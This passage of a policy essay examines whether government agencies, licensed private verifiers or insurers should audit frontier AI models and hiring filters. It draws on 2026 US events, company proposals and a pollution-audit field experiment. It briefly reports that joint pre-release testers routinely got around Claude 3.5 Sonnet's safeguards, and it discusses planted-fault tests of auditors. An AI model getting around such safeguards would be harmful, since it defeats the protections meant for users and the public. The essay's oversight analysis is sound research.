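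NIST's centre tests models only with their developers' consent. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government, and directs its safety testing towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre therefore does some of the work of inspection without a law requiring companies to take part.

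### Building an agency while the models change

Ball wrote in June that a safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. Creating an agency takes much longer than writing a standard. If Congress took a year to pass a law and the agency took another year to hire staff, the inspectors would start work six model generations late, assuming developers replaced their best models every four months. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties shows that such delays happen.

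A slow inspector can also cost the company money. Ball points out that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day wait for inspectors uses up a quarter of it, unless the company would have spent the time on its own tests anyway.

Most of the private inspectors who would replace officials don't exist yet either. Ball concedes that it will take time to pass the law he wants and build the organisations it needs. Groups such as METR give the private side a small head start.

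Ball also proposes a remedy for the speed problem, and it would help a public agency just as much. He wants auditors to examine the developer as a whole instead of each model, because companies produce many models and may one day update the models' weights every hour. An inspector who already knows how a company runs its tests, keeps its records and decides on releases doesn't have to start again for each new model.

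Britain has shown that a government can build a testing body fairly quickly. It launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. A year later, the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found that testers could routinely get around the model's built-in safeguards, an unwelcome finding about a leading company's new product.

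### Pay, computing power and hiring

According to Ball, inspectors of frontier developers will need to be top technical experts, who expect salaries far above government pay scales and large amounts of computing power at short notice. He adds that the law often bars federal agencies from hiring and buying that quickly. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates go straight into the private sector, and that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately held.

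The American centre gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November. That would pay for the computing in only 25 investigations like the one that followed the Hugging Face attack, with nothing left for salaries.

But Congress chose this small budget and could raise it. The British institute gets about eight times as much, although Britain's AI industry is much smaller than America's. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that public bodies in places like the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. If 300 people cost $250,000 each, including overheads, the total would be $75 million a year. The paper puts the US generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024, so a charge of 0.3 per cent, like those that large banks pay for their supervision,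 would have covered it.

Pay is a harder problem than the total budget, because an agency may have the money but lack permission to offer competitive salaries. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory. Public bodies in other fields do recruit specialists. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up more than 70 per cent of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

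The British institute has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also built Inspect, free software for running evaluations that other evaluators now use. This is a good answer to Ball's doubt that agencies can invent new methods of auditing. Public inspectors won't match the pay at a frontier developer, but neither can non-profit evaluators, and some people will accept less money for work they think is important.

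A weaker version of the premise still holds. ARI argues that the government's likely limit is "one of volume, not competence". An agency could keep enough experts to understand a handful of frontier developers, but probably not enough to examine all of them continuously, let alone thousands of hiring-filter vendors. It would need experts even if private auditors did all the inspections, because officials must be able to judge an audit to supervise the auditors.

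### What happened to the American centre in 2026

The premise about political interference has the best evidence, nearly all of it from one year in one country.

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director on a Monday in April. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out that Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his past at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. On either account, Burns lost the job too soon for poor performance to have been the reason.

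Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

Officials also restricted what the centre could publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new testing order. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt was not complete. Assessing foreign models is part of the centre's job, but if it regularly published its findings on Chinese models and withheld those on American ones, the public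 would learn very little about the systems it uses most.

Ball also writes that the centre's staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not communicate with other agencies. No other report confirms this. According to Gizmodo's summary, the centre continued to evaluate models and work with other agencies, which is hard to reconcile with a complete stop. The order may have covered only some of the work, or Ball may have heard an exaggerated account.

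A stop-work order can halt government inspections. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) found that such orders had temporarily stopped staff at the US consumer finance regulator from doing enforcement and supervision work.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a story in The Information, reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer to the White House. Six months earlier, two White House officials had been invited to help run the centre. The official explanation was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics feared that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to please the AI industry, while others thought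 the move might bring it more money and attention.

The evidence of interference so far is serious, but it concerns who runs the centre and what it publishes, not altered test results. Inspectors who report to the White House also depend on who works there. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap left by the departure of Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who had coordinated AI policy for the previous eight months.

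### The testing order and the charge of licensing

Trump signed the testing order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

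Ball argued that it would create licensing in practice, and wrote later in June that two cases had proved him right.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had been on sale for three days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the ban also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if it decides that Anthropic has broken those promises.

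In the other, gentler case, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted only government-approved partners to have GPT-5.6 at first. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that general release would follow on 9 July, after government testing. A White House official denied having approved anything, saying in another Axios *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted."

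Ball is about half right, because "licensing in practice" is a fair description of June 2026 but a poor description of the order. The Commerce Department stopped Fable with export controls, a separate power that it would have had without the testing order, and OpenAI was free to refuse the request. But OpenAI had just watched the government force its main rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason not to risk refusing.

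The worst part of this episode was that nobody could say what a model had to do to pass. Ball thought the administration itself did not know. ARI, which wants much more government inspection than Ball does, also complains that the criteria are unspecified. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that more than two dozen groups had asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework.

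### Protecting inspectors from politicians

The usual reply to these events is that a legislature can protect an agency by giving its director a fixed term, funding its work from fees instead of an annual budget, and requiring it to publish its findings by a set date. The American centre apparently had too little such protection to keep its director or its reports.

Legal protection works only partly. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that planned staff cuts at the consumer finance regulator had little effect on operations because courts halted them, but that stop-work orders did interrupt supervision. Presidents can also remove protections. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reported that Trump had removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers, which makes them much easier to dismiss. Inspectors without job security have a reason to avoid findings that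 would annoy the president.

The problem also exists in Britain, where ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias. That is a legitimate choice for an elected government, but it may not serve job applicants rejected by a biased hiring filter.

Private inspectors also face pressure, from the clients who pay them and from governments that may license them, so it is safer to have more than one kind of inspector. Suppose political leaders have a 10 per cent chance of stopping the public inspectors in any given year. Over eight years, the chance of at least one year without inspection is about 57 per cent. If private inspectors work alongside the public ones, with a separate 10 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one year with no inspectors falls to about 8 per cent. The actual benefit would be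 smaller, because a hostile government could go after both kinds of inspector and the two risks would not be independent.

### Governments as customers

A government that inspects an AI company may also want to buy from it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A few months later, another department forced Anthropic's best models offline. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued that the move looked like payback.

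The evidence for that motive is mostly the timing and the history of the dispute. The official explanation, that hostile users might get past Fable's safeguards, is plausible, and the government soon asked OpenAI to limit its model too. But when a government is both a disappointed customer and a safety inspector, outsiders can't easily tell whether safety concerns or the dispute led to its decision, so even a correct decision will look suspicious.

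The conflict can also make a government too lenient. Under the testing order, officials must help federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The NSA decides which models the order covers. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may see a model's hacking ability as useful as well as dangerous.

Governments also tend to inspect for the dangers that worry them. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. Hatheway, who would prefer a network of independent institutes at universities and non-profits, objects that a review run by intelligence agencies would neglect matters such as privacy and the reliability of information.

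The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it leaves the outside assessment of police biometrics to a public authority. These are some of the systems with which a state can do the most harm, yet they get either no outside inspection or one by another part of the state.

Handing the work to private auditors would not remove these exemptions. Private auditors have no special right to enter a military base, and only a change in the law can give them one. The conflict of interest is a better argument for separating the agencies that inspect AI from the agencies that buy it than for using private auditors. Separate public bodies can be quite critical of each other, as the New York State Comptroller was of the city's regulator.

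### Inspectors whom other countries will accept

Ball hopes that foreign regulators will accept audits of American developers, which would spare the companies a separate inspection in every market. He thinks a private body is more likely to earn the regulators' trust than an agency of a government whose foreign policy keeps changing.

The testing centre's official duties support his argument. They include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a European regulator could hardly treat the centre as neutral. The restrictions on Fable made the problem worse because they singled out foreigners. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

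Moving the work to an American company would solve only part of the problem, because the company would still have to obey American law. The Fable restrictions applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so they would presumably also have shut out a private auditor's foreign staff. And the European Commission could still use its own powers to evaluate a model, whoever had already inspected it in the US.

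Other industries give some support to both sides. Private classification societies inspect ships on behalf of many governments at once, which is roughly what Ball wants for AI. But American and European aviation regulators are public bodies, and they also rely on much of each other's work. However, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the European regulator insisted on its own review before it let the model fly again. Whether other countries accept an inspection seems to depend on the inspector's record and on agreements between states at least as much as on who employs the inspector.

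### When an audit needs a public body

Stein and colleagues approached the choice between public and private auditors by comparing nine existing schemes, including those for aircraft, radio devices, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. They propose three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the risks are severe or poorly understood, if claims are costly to verify, or if the auditor must see sensitive information.
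2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

Nuclear cybersecurity involves potentially catastrophic harm, restricted information and few companies, so public bodies judge the evidence themselves and collect much of it. Private parties do most of the auditing for radio devices because the devices are far more numerous and usually much less dangerous.

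For advanced AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle standard black-box tests and most checks of a company's management and security. By the same reasoning, private auditors should probably inspect hiring filters, because there are many vendors and the tests reveal little dangerous information.

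The argument that government agencies are too slow and inflexible is weaker when there are few companies to inspect. An agency that can manage only a few inspections at a time may be good enough for a market with five companies, even though it would be a poor choice for one with 5,000.

The paper also gives a reason for public bodies to start early. In aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to the industry, wrote clearer guidelines, and gradually let private auditors do more of the work. Ball instead expects private auditors to learn first and perhaps a government agency to write the standards later. Stein and colleagues warn that private bodies may keep what they learn to themselves, as oil companies did with their research on climate change.

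The study's evidence is fairly thin, however. Its nine cases can show which industries use public auditors, but it did not measure whether those auditors do a better job. It assumes that a scheme is effective if it fits the conditions of its industry. It also counts public bodies among the most independent auditors, which is harder to accept after the events of 2026.

### A plan with government as the main examiner

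ARI would have the government inspect any developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Some federal teams would test the models and others would examine the developer's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff examine the largest banks.

ARI's plan separates compliance assurance, which checks whether a company follows its own published safety framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets the government's minimum standards. If a company promises to check every week for attempts to steal its weights, a competent private auditor can verify whether it does. Whether weekly checks are enough is partly a decision about how much risk the public should bear, and under the plan the government would never delegate that decision.

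Private bodies could take on some of the compliance work in stages:

| Phase | Who examines each developer in a given area of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government alone |
| Two | The government and one licensed private body, which the developer chooses |
| Three | Two licensed private bodies, one chosen by the developer and one by the government |

A new phase would begin only when officials certified that enough private capacity existed. In every phase, the government would do some of the examinations itself to maintain its skills and check the private results. The plan would work even if no private market developed, though more slowly.

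ARI also tries to limit political abuse. An emergency order against a developer would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its restrictions on Fable before a judge within days.

Courts are better at restraining a government than at making it act. A president who disliked inspections could leave the federal teams without money or a director, as happened at the testing centre, and phase one has no private examiners to take over. ARI also suggests that the commerce secretary, a political appointee, could certify that the private market was ready. It would be safer to let at least one private body examine each developer from the start, even if its conclusions counted for little at first.

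### What the five premises leave standing

Suppose all five premises are true. They would still mostly concern who carries out the inspections:

| If this is true | Requiring inspection | Carrying it out | Acting on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies are slow to build | The law should set aims and leave detailed tests to others | Favours organisations that already exist | Existing regulators and courts could start |
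| Agencies lack pay and computing power | Little effect | Favours outside help, especially for routine work | Officials need enough expertise to understand a report |
| Political leaders interfere | They may weaken or repeal the law | Favours inspectors whom they can't dismiss | They may ignore a bad result or punish a company they dislike |
| Governments use AI | The law may exempt their own systems | Favours inspectors with no link to the buyers | An agency may protect its supplier |
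| Other countries distrust the inspectors | Each country makes its own law | Favours inspectors whom several countries recognise | Each country enforces its own law |

Political interference affects the other two jobs most, but using private inspectors would not fix that. The Commerce Department didn't need a public inspector to take Fable offline, and a private auditor's certificate would not have stopped the department. Published standards and quick access to a court would have helped much more. Independent inspectors could still be valuable if they are free to publish, because the public would then know if a government ignored a dangerous result.

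It also does not follow from the premises that a scheme can work without the state. Only a state can force an unwilling company to give inspectors access, punish it for lying to them, or order it to withdraw a product. The British institute has skilled testers and a record of publishing awkward findings. But it has no mandate, so Anthropic could decline to submit a model to it, and could have done so even if private auditors had replaced its staff.

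A state also has a much better claim than companies or their auditors to decide how much danger the public should accept. Elections are a crude way to supervise AI testing, and most voters will never read an evaluation, but they can remove a government that gets this decision wrong, and they have no such power over the board of an auditing firm.

Ball accepts a large role for the state. It would license the auditors, and either require the largest developers to hold a certificate or reward those that do, for example by buying only from them. National-security agencies would keep testing models for the threats they understand best. His argument therefore supports the narrow version of Trestman's claim, that the scheme does not need officials to run the inspections, but not the wide version, that it needs no legal authority.

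Even the narrow conclusion that governments should not carry out the inspections follows only if somebody else would inspect better. A government agency with slow procedures, underpaid staff and exposure to political pressure may still be preferable to an auditor who depends on fees from the company being inspected.

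## Private auditors licensed by the state

A government that does not want to run inspections itself can license private firms to run them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, called an early version of this idea "regulatory markets". In such a market, developers must buy oversight from private regulators, which the government licenses and holds to its safety standards (Gabriel Weil, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026).

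The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's similar plan for private auditors into model legislation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). In the basic version, developers choose whether to take part. But Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

### From a safety goal to a court order

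An unsigned handout, *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, sets out most of the steps. Applied to the hiring filter, they would look like this:

1. The government consults the public and sets an outcome, such as that equally qualified men and women should have the same chance of an interview.
2. It licenses private bodies that have the right expertise and are independent of the industry.
3. Each IVO works out how to test for the outcome, including how many pairs of applications to send and how large a difference to tolerate.
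4. The vendor asks an IVO to examine the filter.
5. If the filter passes, the vendor gets a certificate, which it loses if the filter later falls short.
6. The government takes away the licence of any IVO that loses its independence.

The certificate needs some legal effect, or failing to earn it would do the vendor little harm. The handout suggests that a state could give certified companies some protection from lawsuits. The draft Great American AI Act relies on punishment instead. As Fathom describes it, an IVO that finds a serious failing in a frontier model would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop or penalise the company. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that supports the draft, adds that IVOs would report to the federal testing centre at least twice a year.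 Under the draft, Congress requires the inspection, the IVO carries it out, and prosecutors and judges act on the result.

The line between setting an outcome and testing for it is less clear. Suppose the government says that a model must not give significant help with biological weapons, and an IVO accepts a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts. The IVO has decided how much danger the public should bear, which is the decision ARI never wants the government to delegate. Fathom is right to prefer standards for outcomes to standards for test methods alone, but a vague outcome lets the IVO set much of the policy.

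Late amendments to California's SB 813 removed the state's duty to develop minimum safety standards, a change that BSA, a software trade association, welcomed. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations. It therefore provides for approved verifiers without setting the level of safety they should require. Companies do not have to hire one, and in a lawsuit an audit is relevant but not conclusive.

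### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal law eight days apart. Both plans include outside auditors, but they give the government very different powers. The table compares Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) with OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The law names four catastrophic risks; an agency sets standards for evaluators | Congress builds on state laws; the federal testing centre sets standards for technical assessments |
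| Who picks the auditor? | The developer, though an agency could assign evaluators at random in high-stakes cases | The developer, for a yearly audit; only certified bodies may do the separate technical assessments |
| Can the government block a release? | Yes, under the options it offers lawmakers | No; the testing centre can only recommend changes |
| What happens to state laws? | They stay unless federal law is at least as strict as the plan's strongest measures | Federal law overrides those on the same frontier risks |

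OpenAI's plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would eventually require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the testing centre missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that this rule would be weakest when the centre was busiest. OpenAI's concern is fair, because without a deadline an understaffed agency could keep a safe model off the market just by being slow. Khan suggests a limited extension, which addresses that concern better than automatic permission does.

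Anthropic's plan would let an agency seek fines or a ban on releasing further models in four situations:

- the developer has not completed or published the required reports
- its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe

Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could prevent abuse by forbidding the agency to act on its own view of the risk. That would restrain a hostile government, but it would also let a developer block government action by finding a lenient private evaluator, unless the agency could show that the evaluator was unfit for the job.

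OpenAI moved somewhat further in September. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, endorsed California's two auditing bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, though OpenAI would prefer federal standards for assessors. He also called for shared rules on when AI development should slow or stop, but did not say who could order a developer to obey them.

### Selection, payment, repeat business and publication

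Both companies call their proposed auditors independent. Their independence would depend on who selects them, who pays them, whether they need the client's future business, and whether they may publish their findings. An auditor can be independent in one of these ways but not in the others.

The obvious weakness of most IVO schemes is that the developer picks its auditor from the licensed list. Suppose a system has a dangerous fault and each of five licensed auditors has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing it. A developer that can try all five and keep the best result has a 41 per cent chance of a pass (1 − 0.9⁵). If the government assigns one auditor, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. If the law lets developers choose, it should at least make them disclose every audit they start, including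 those they abandon.

SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses a market rate, but bans fees that depend on the result. This prevents the most blatant kind of bribe, in which a company pays more for a favorable assessment. Anthropic would go further and have the government or a common industry fund pay IVOs.

Even a fixed fee doesn't remove the pressure to please the client if the auditor hopes to be hired again. Suppose a client brings in a profit of $200,000 a year and would stay for five more years after a favourable report, but leave after an unfavourable one. A false pass is worth $1 million to the auditor. If a supervisor has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, the penalty must be above $5 million to make honesty more profitable. In general, the penalty has to exceed *nπ*/*p*, where *n* is the number of years of business at stake, *π* the yearly profit and *p* the chance of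 exposure.

Neither SB 813 nor OpenAI's plan limits how long an auditor may keep a client. Frequent rotation would lose knowledge, however, because each new auditor has to learn how the company works. A single appointment of perhaps four or five years, which the developer can neither end early nor renew, would keep most of that knowledge and remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer in order to keep the contract.

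Anthropic's plan has the best rules on publication. Evaluators would have to publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. They would have to keep the developer's secrets but would otherwise be largely free to publish. Anthropic has since given new evaluators less freedom, keeping a right to approve their reports. Under OpenAI's plan, the findings of technical assessments would go to the federal testing centre, with no stated right for assessors to publish them. California's IVOs will have to report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding, so the public may learn how an IVO tests systems but not which systems failed.

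### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

Weil's first objection to the IVO scheme is that competition will make auditors lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers could choose which credit-rating agency would judge how safe their bonds were. They shopped for the best rating, and the agencies were under pressure to give it.

Business interests, as well as any lack of skill, appear to have affected the agencies' ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one agency judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.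 A licence that tested only for competence would not have solved this problem.

In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings in advance. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result is a similar remedy with the same gap, because an auditor that has already been paid may still want to be hired again.

Weil thinks legal protection makes matters worse because it encourages a developer to do only what earns the protection, rather than whatever reduces the danger at the lowest cost. An earlier version of SB 813 would have offered such protection, but the signed law does not.

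Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke a lax auditor's licence, and that private certification has worked before. Their favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and other products in the US. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and people still trust its mark. Weil answers that the fire insurers who backed the laboratory when it began in 1894 lost money when it made mistakes. Manufacturers pay today, but their customers want honest tests because a faulty toaster could burn them. Many of the people at risk from AI, such as job applicants, are not the customers.

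That is a good reason to distrust auditors whom developers choose and pay, but a weaker argument against licensed auditors in general, because a law could change who chooses and pays them.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best direct evidence that such a change can work comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and many of them pay a private firm to do it. The rules included many safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year and could lose their certificates for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than the pollution readings would have cost to take, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

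Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. Their trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private firms. They randomly chose 233 plants for the reform and left the others under the old system for two years, 2009 and 2010. For the chosen plants:

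- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the readings and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate the re-checks showed the reports to be.

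Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly for the plants in the reform, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

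The plants also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a cut that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about 42nd cleanest out of 100. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The researchers also tested extra government inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report for the trial's funder, gives preliminary results. Recently retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that the extra visits did little to deter plants because an inspection was still several steps away from punishment. The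 result suggests that paying for more visits may achieve little if they have no consequences, though it does not show that public inspectors are worse than private ones.

### What carries over to AI

The trial shows that certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence can all fail when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. This is a serious warning for the several American AI proposals that rely heavily on licensing. The trial also strongly supports changing how auditors are chosen and how they are paid together, and having someone re-check their work.

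The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. A law that assigned auditors at random but left out the re-checks would rely on a combination the experiment didn't test.

Pollution is also easier to re-check than the safety of an AI model. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney a week later and compare readings, but two good teams could study the same frontier model and disagree about whether it might help someone build a weapon. Re-checks would work best on the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether a test result is reproducible or a log is complete. Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky for the rest, because a bonus for agreeing with the re-checker gives them a reason to avoid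 unusual but correct conclusions.

Re-checks also identify lenient auditors faster when there are many audits. Auditors in Gujarat visited each of 233 plants three times a year, so re-checking 20 per cent of visits meant about 140 re-checks a year. With five frontier developers, each audited once a year, the same rate would produce one re-check a year, and identifying a lenient auditor would take a very long time. Hiring filters are much more like Gujarat's plants, because there are many of them and the tests are fairly standard.

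If random assignment also means that a new firm audits a frontier developer every year, more people learn the developer's secrets each time, a problem that hardly arises with chimney audits. Having someone other than the developer appoint an auditor for a long term would avoid most of this.

Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it often punished plants when it had evidence against them. Plants polluted less when audit reports became more honest because they expected the regulator to act on the reports. More honest AI audits might change little under a law like SB 813, which lets companies avoid audits and sets no penalty for a bad result.

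### Who checks the auditors?

Weil's second objection is that someone has to notice when an IVO is too lenient. That takes a public body with enough expertise to question technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government could build such a body, he argues, there would be much less reason to hire private auditors.

He is partly right, but supervising an audit takes less expertise than carrying it out. An official does not need to understand neural networks to find out who paid an auditor, how long it has kept the same client, or whether it hired the client's former staff. In Gujarat, outside technical agencies repeated the measurements, so the regulator did not need its own staff to do so.

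A supervisor could also test AI auditors by planting faults in the systems they inspect, as regulators could with watchbots. This would be very hard to do in a factory. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The supervisor would not have to be a better investigator than the auditor, because it would already know what the faults were. An auditor that normally finds 40 per cent of such faults has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding at least eight out of ten, so even ten trials would expose most incompetent firms. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, however, and an auditor that recognised the test could work unusually hard on it.

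One existing model is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private, non-profit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine audit firms. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the proposal. Listed companies still pay their auditors, which leaves a conflict of interest for the board to police.

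California is building a weaker version for AI. According to CalMatters' summary of AB 1405, the bill bars auditors from discussing a job with a company while they take part in its audit, and from auditing a company if their interests could impair their objectivity. A state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The summary may not reflect every late amendment. The register also has a narrow scope. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Someone who tests a frontier model for dangers that no state law mentions would probably not need to register.

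A better board for AI would discipline auditors after a failure, but it would also collect a levy from developers, appoint and pay the auditors, order re-checks and run trials with planted faults. With that much power, it would need some of the same protection from politicians as a public inspectorate. But it could operate with a much smaller staff than an agency that carried out every inspection itself.

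### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil would rather have auditors lose money when they are wrong. He proposes that the law make AI developers carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. The insurer would then do the job of an IVO:

1. The government sets the minimum amount of cover.
2. The insurer examines the developer, using its own experts or an outside evaluator.
3. It sets a price and conditions, such as stronger security during tests.
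4. It keeps watching the developer, because it will have to pay if something goes wrong.
5. A large change, such as a new training run or a decision to release a model's weights, leads to a fresh assessment.

If an insurer thinks a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, it has to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If better containment would halve the risk, the insurer could charge $10 million less, and the developer would have a good reason to pay for the containment. A lenient insurer would attract clients, as a lenient auditor does, but it would also have to pay their claims.

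Sceptics object that nobody has enough data to set a fair price. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that they can charge more when a developer is hard to assess. Such pricing would reward developers for being open. Some insurers already sell policies that cover AI errors, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

Insurance works only for harm that leads to a claim. Job applicants who don't know that software rejected them will not sue, so an insurer has little reason to worry about a biased hiring filter. Officials would also need some idea of how dangerous the models are to choose between $1 billion and $100 billion of minimum cover. This makes the government's part less simple than Weil expects, even if it only has to set that minimum and check that insurers could pay.

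The most serious limit, which Weil accepts, is that no insurer could pay for the largest catastrophes. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster on that scale, and the insurer can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. The expected damage is $16 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. The premium would therefore reflect less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the expected damage, and for this kind of risk the insurer would have little more at stake than an ordinary auditor.

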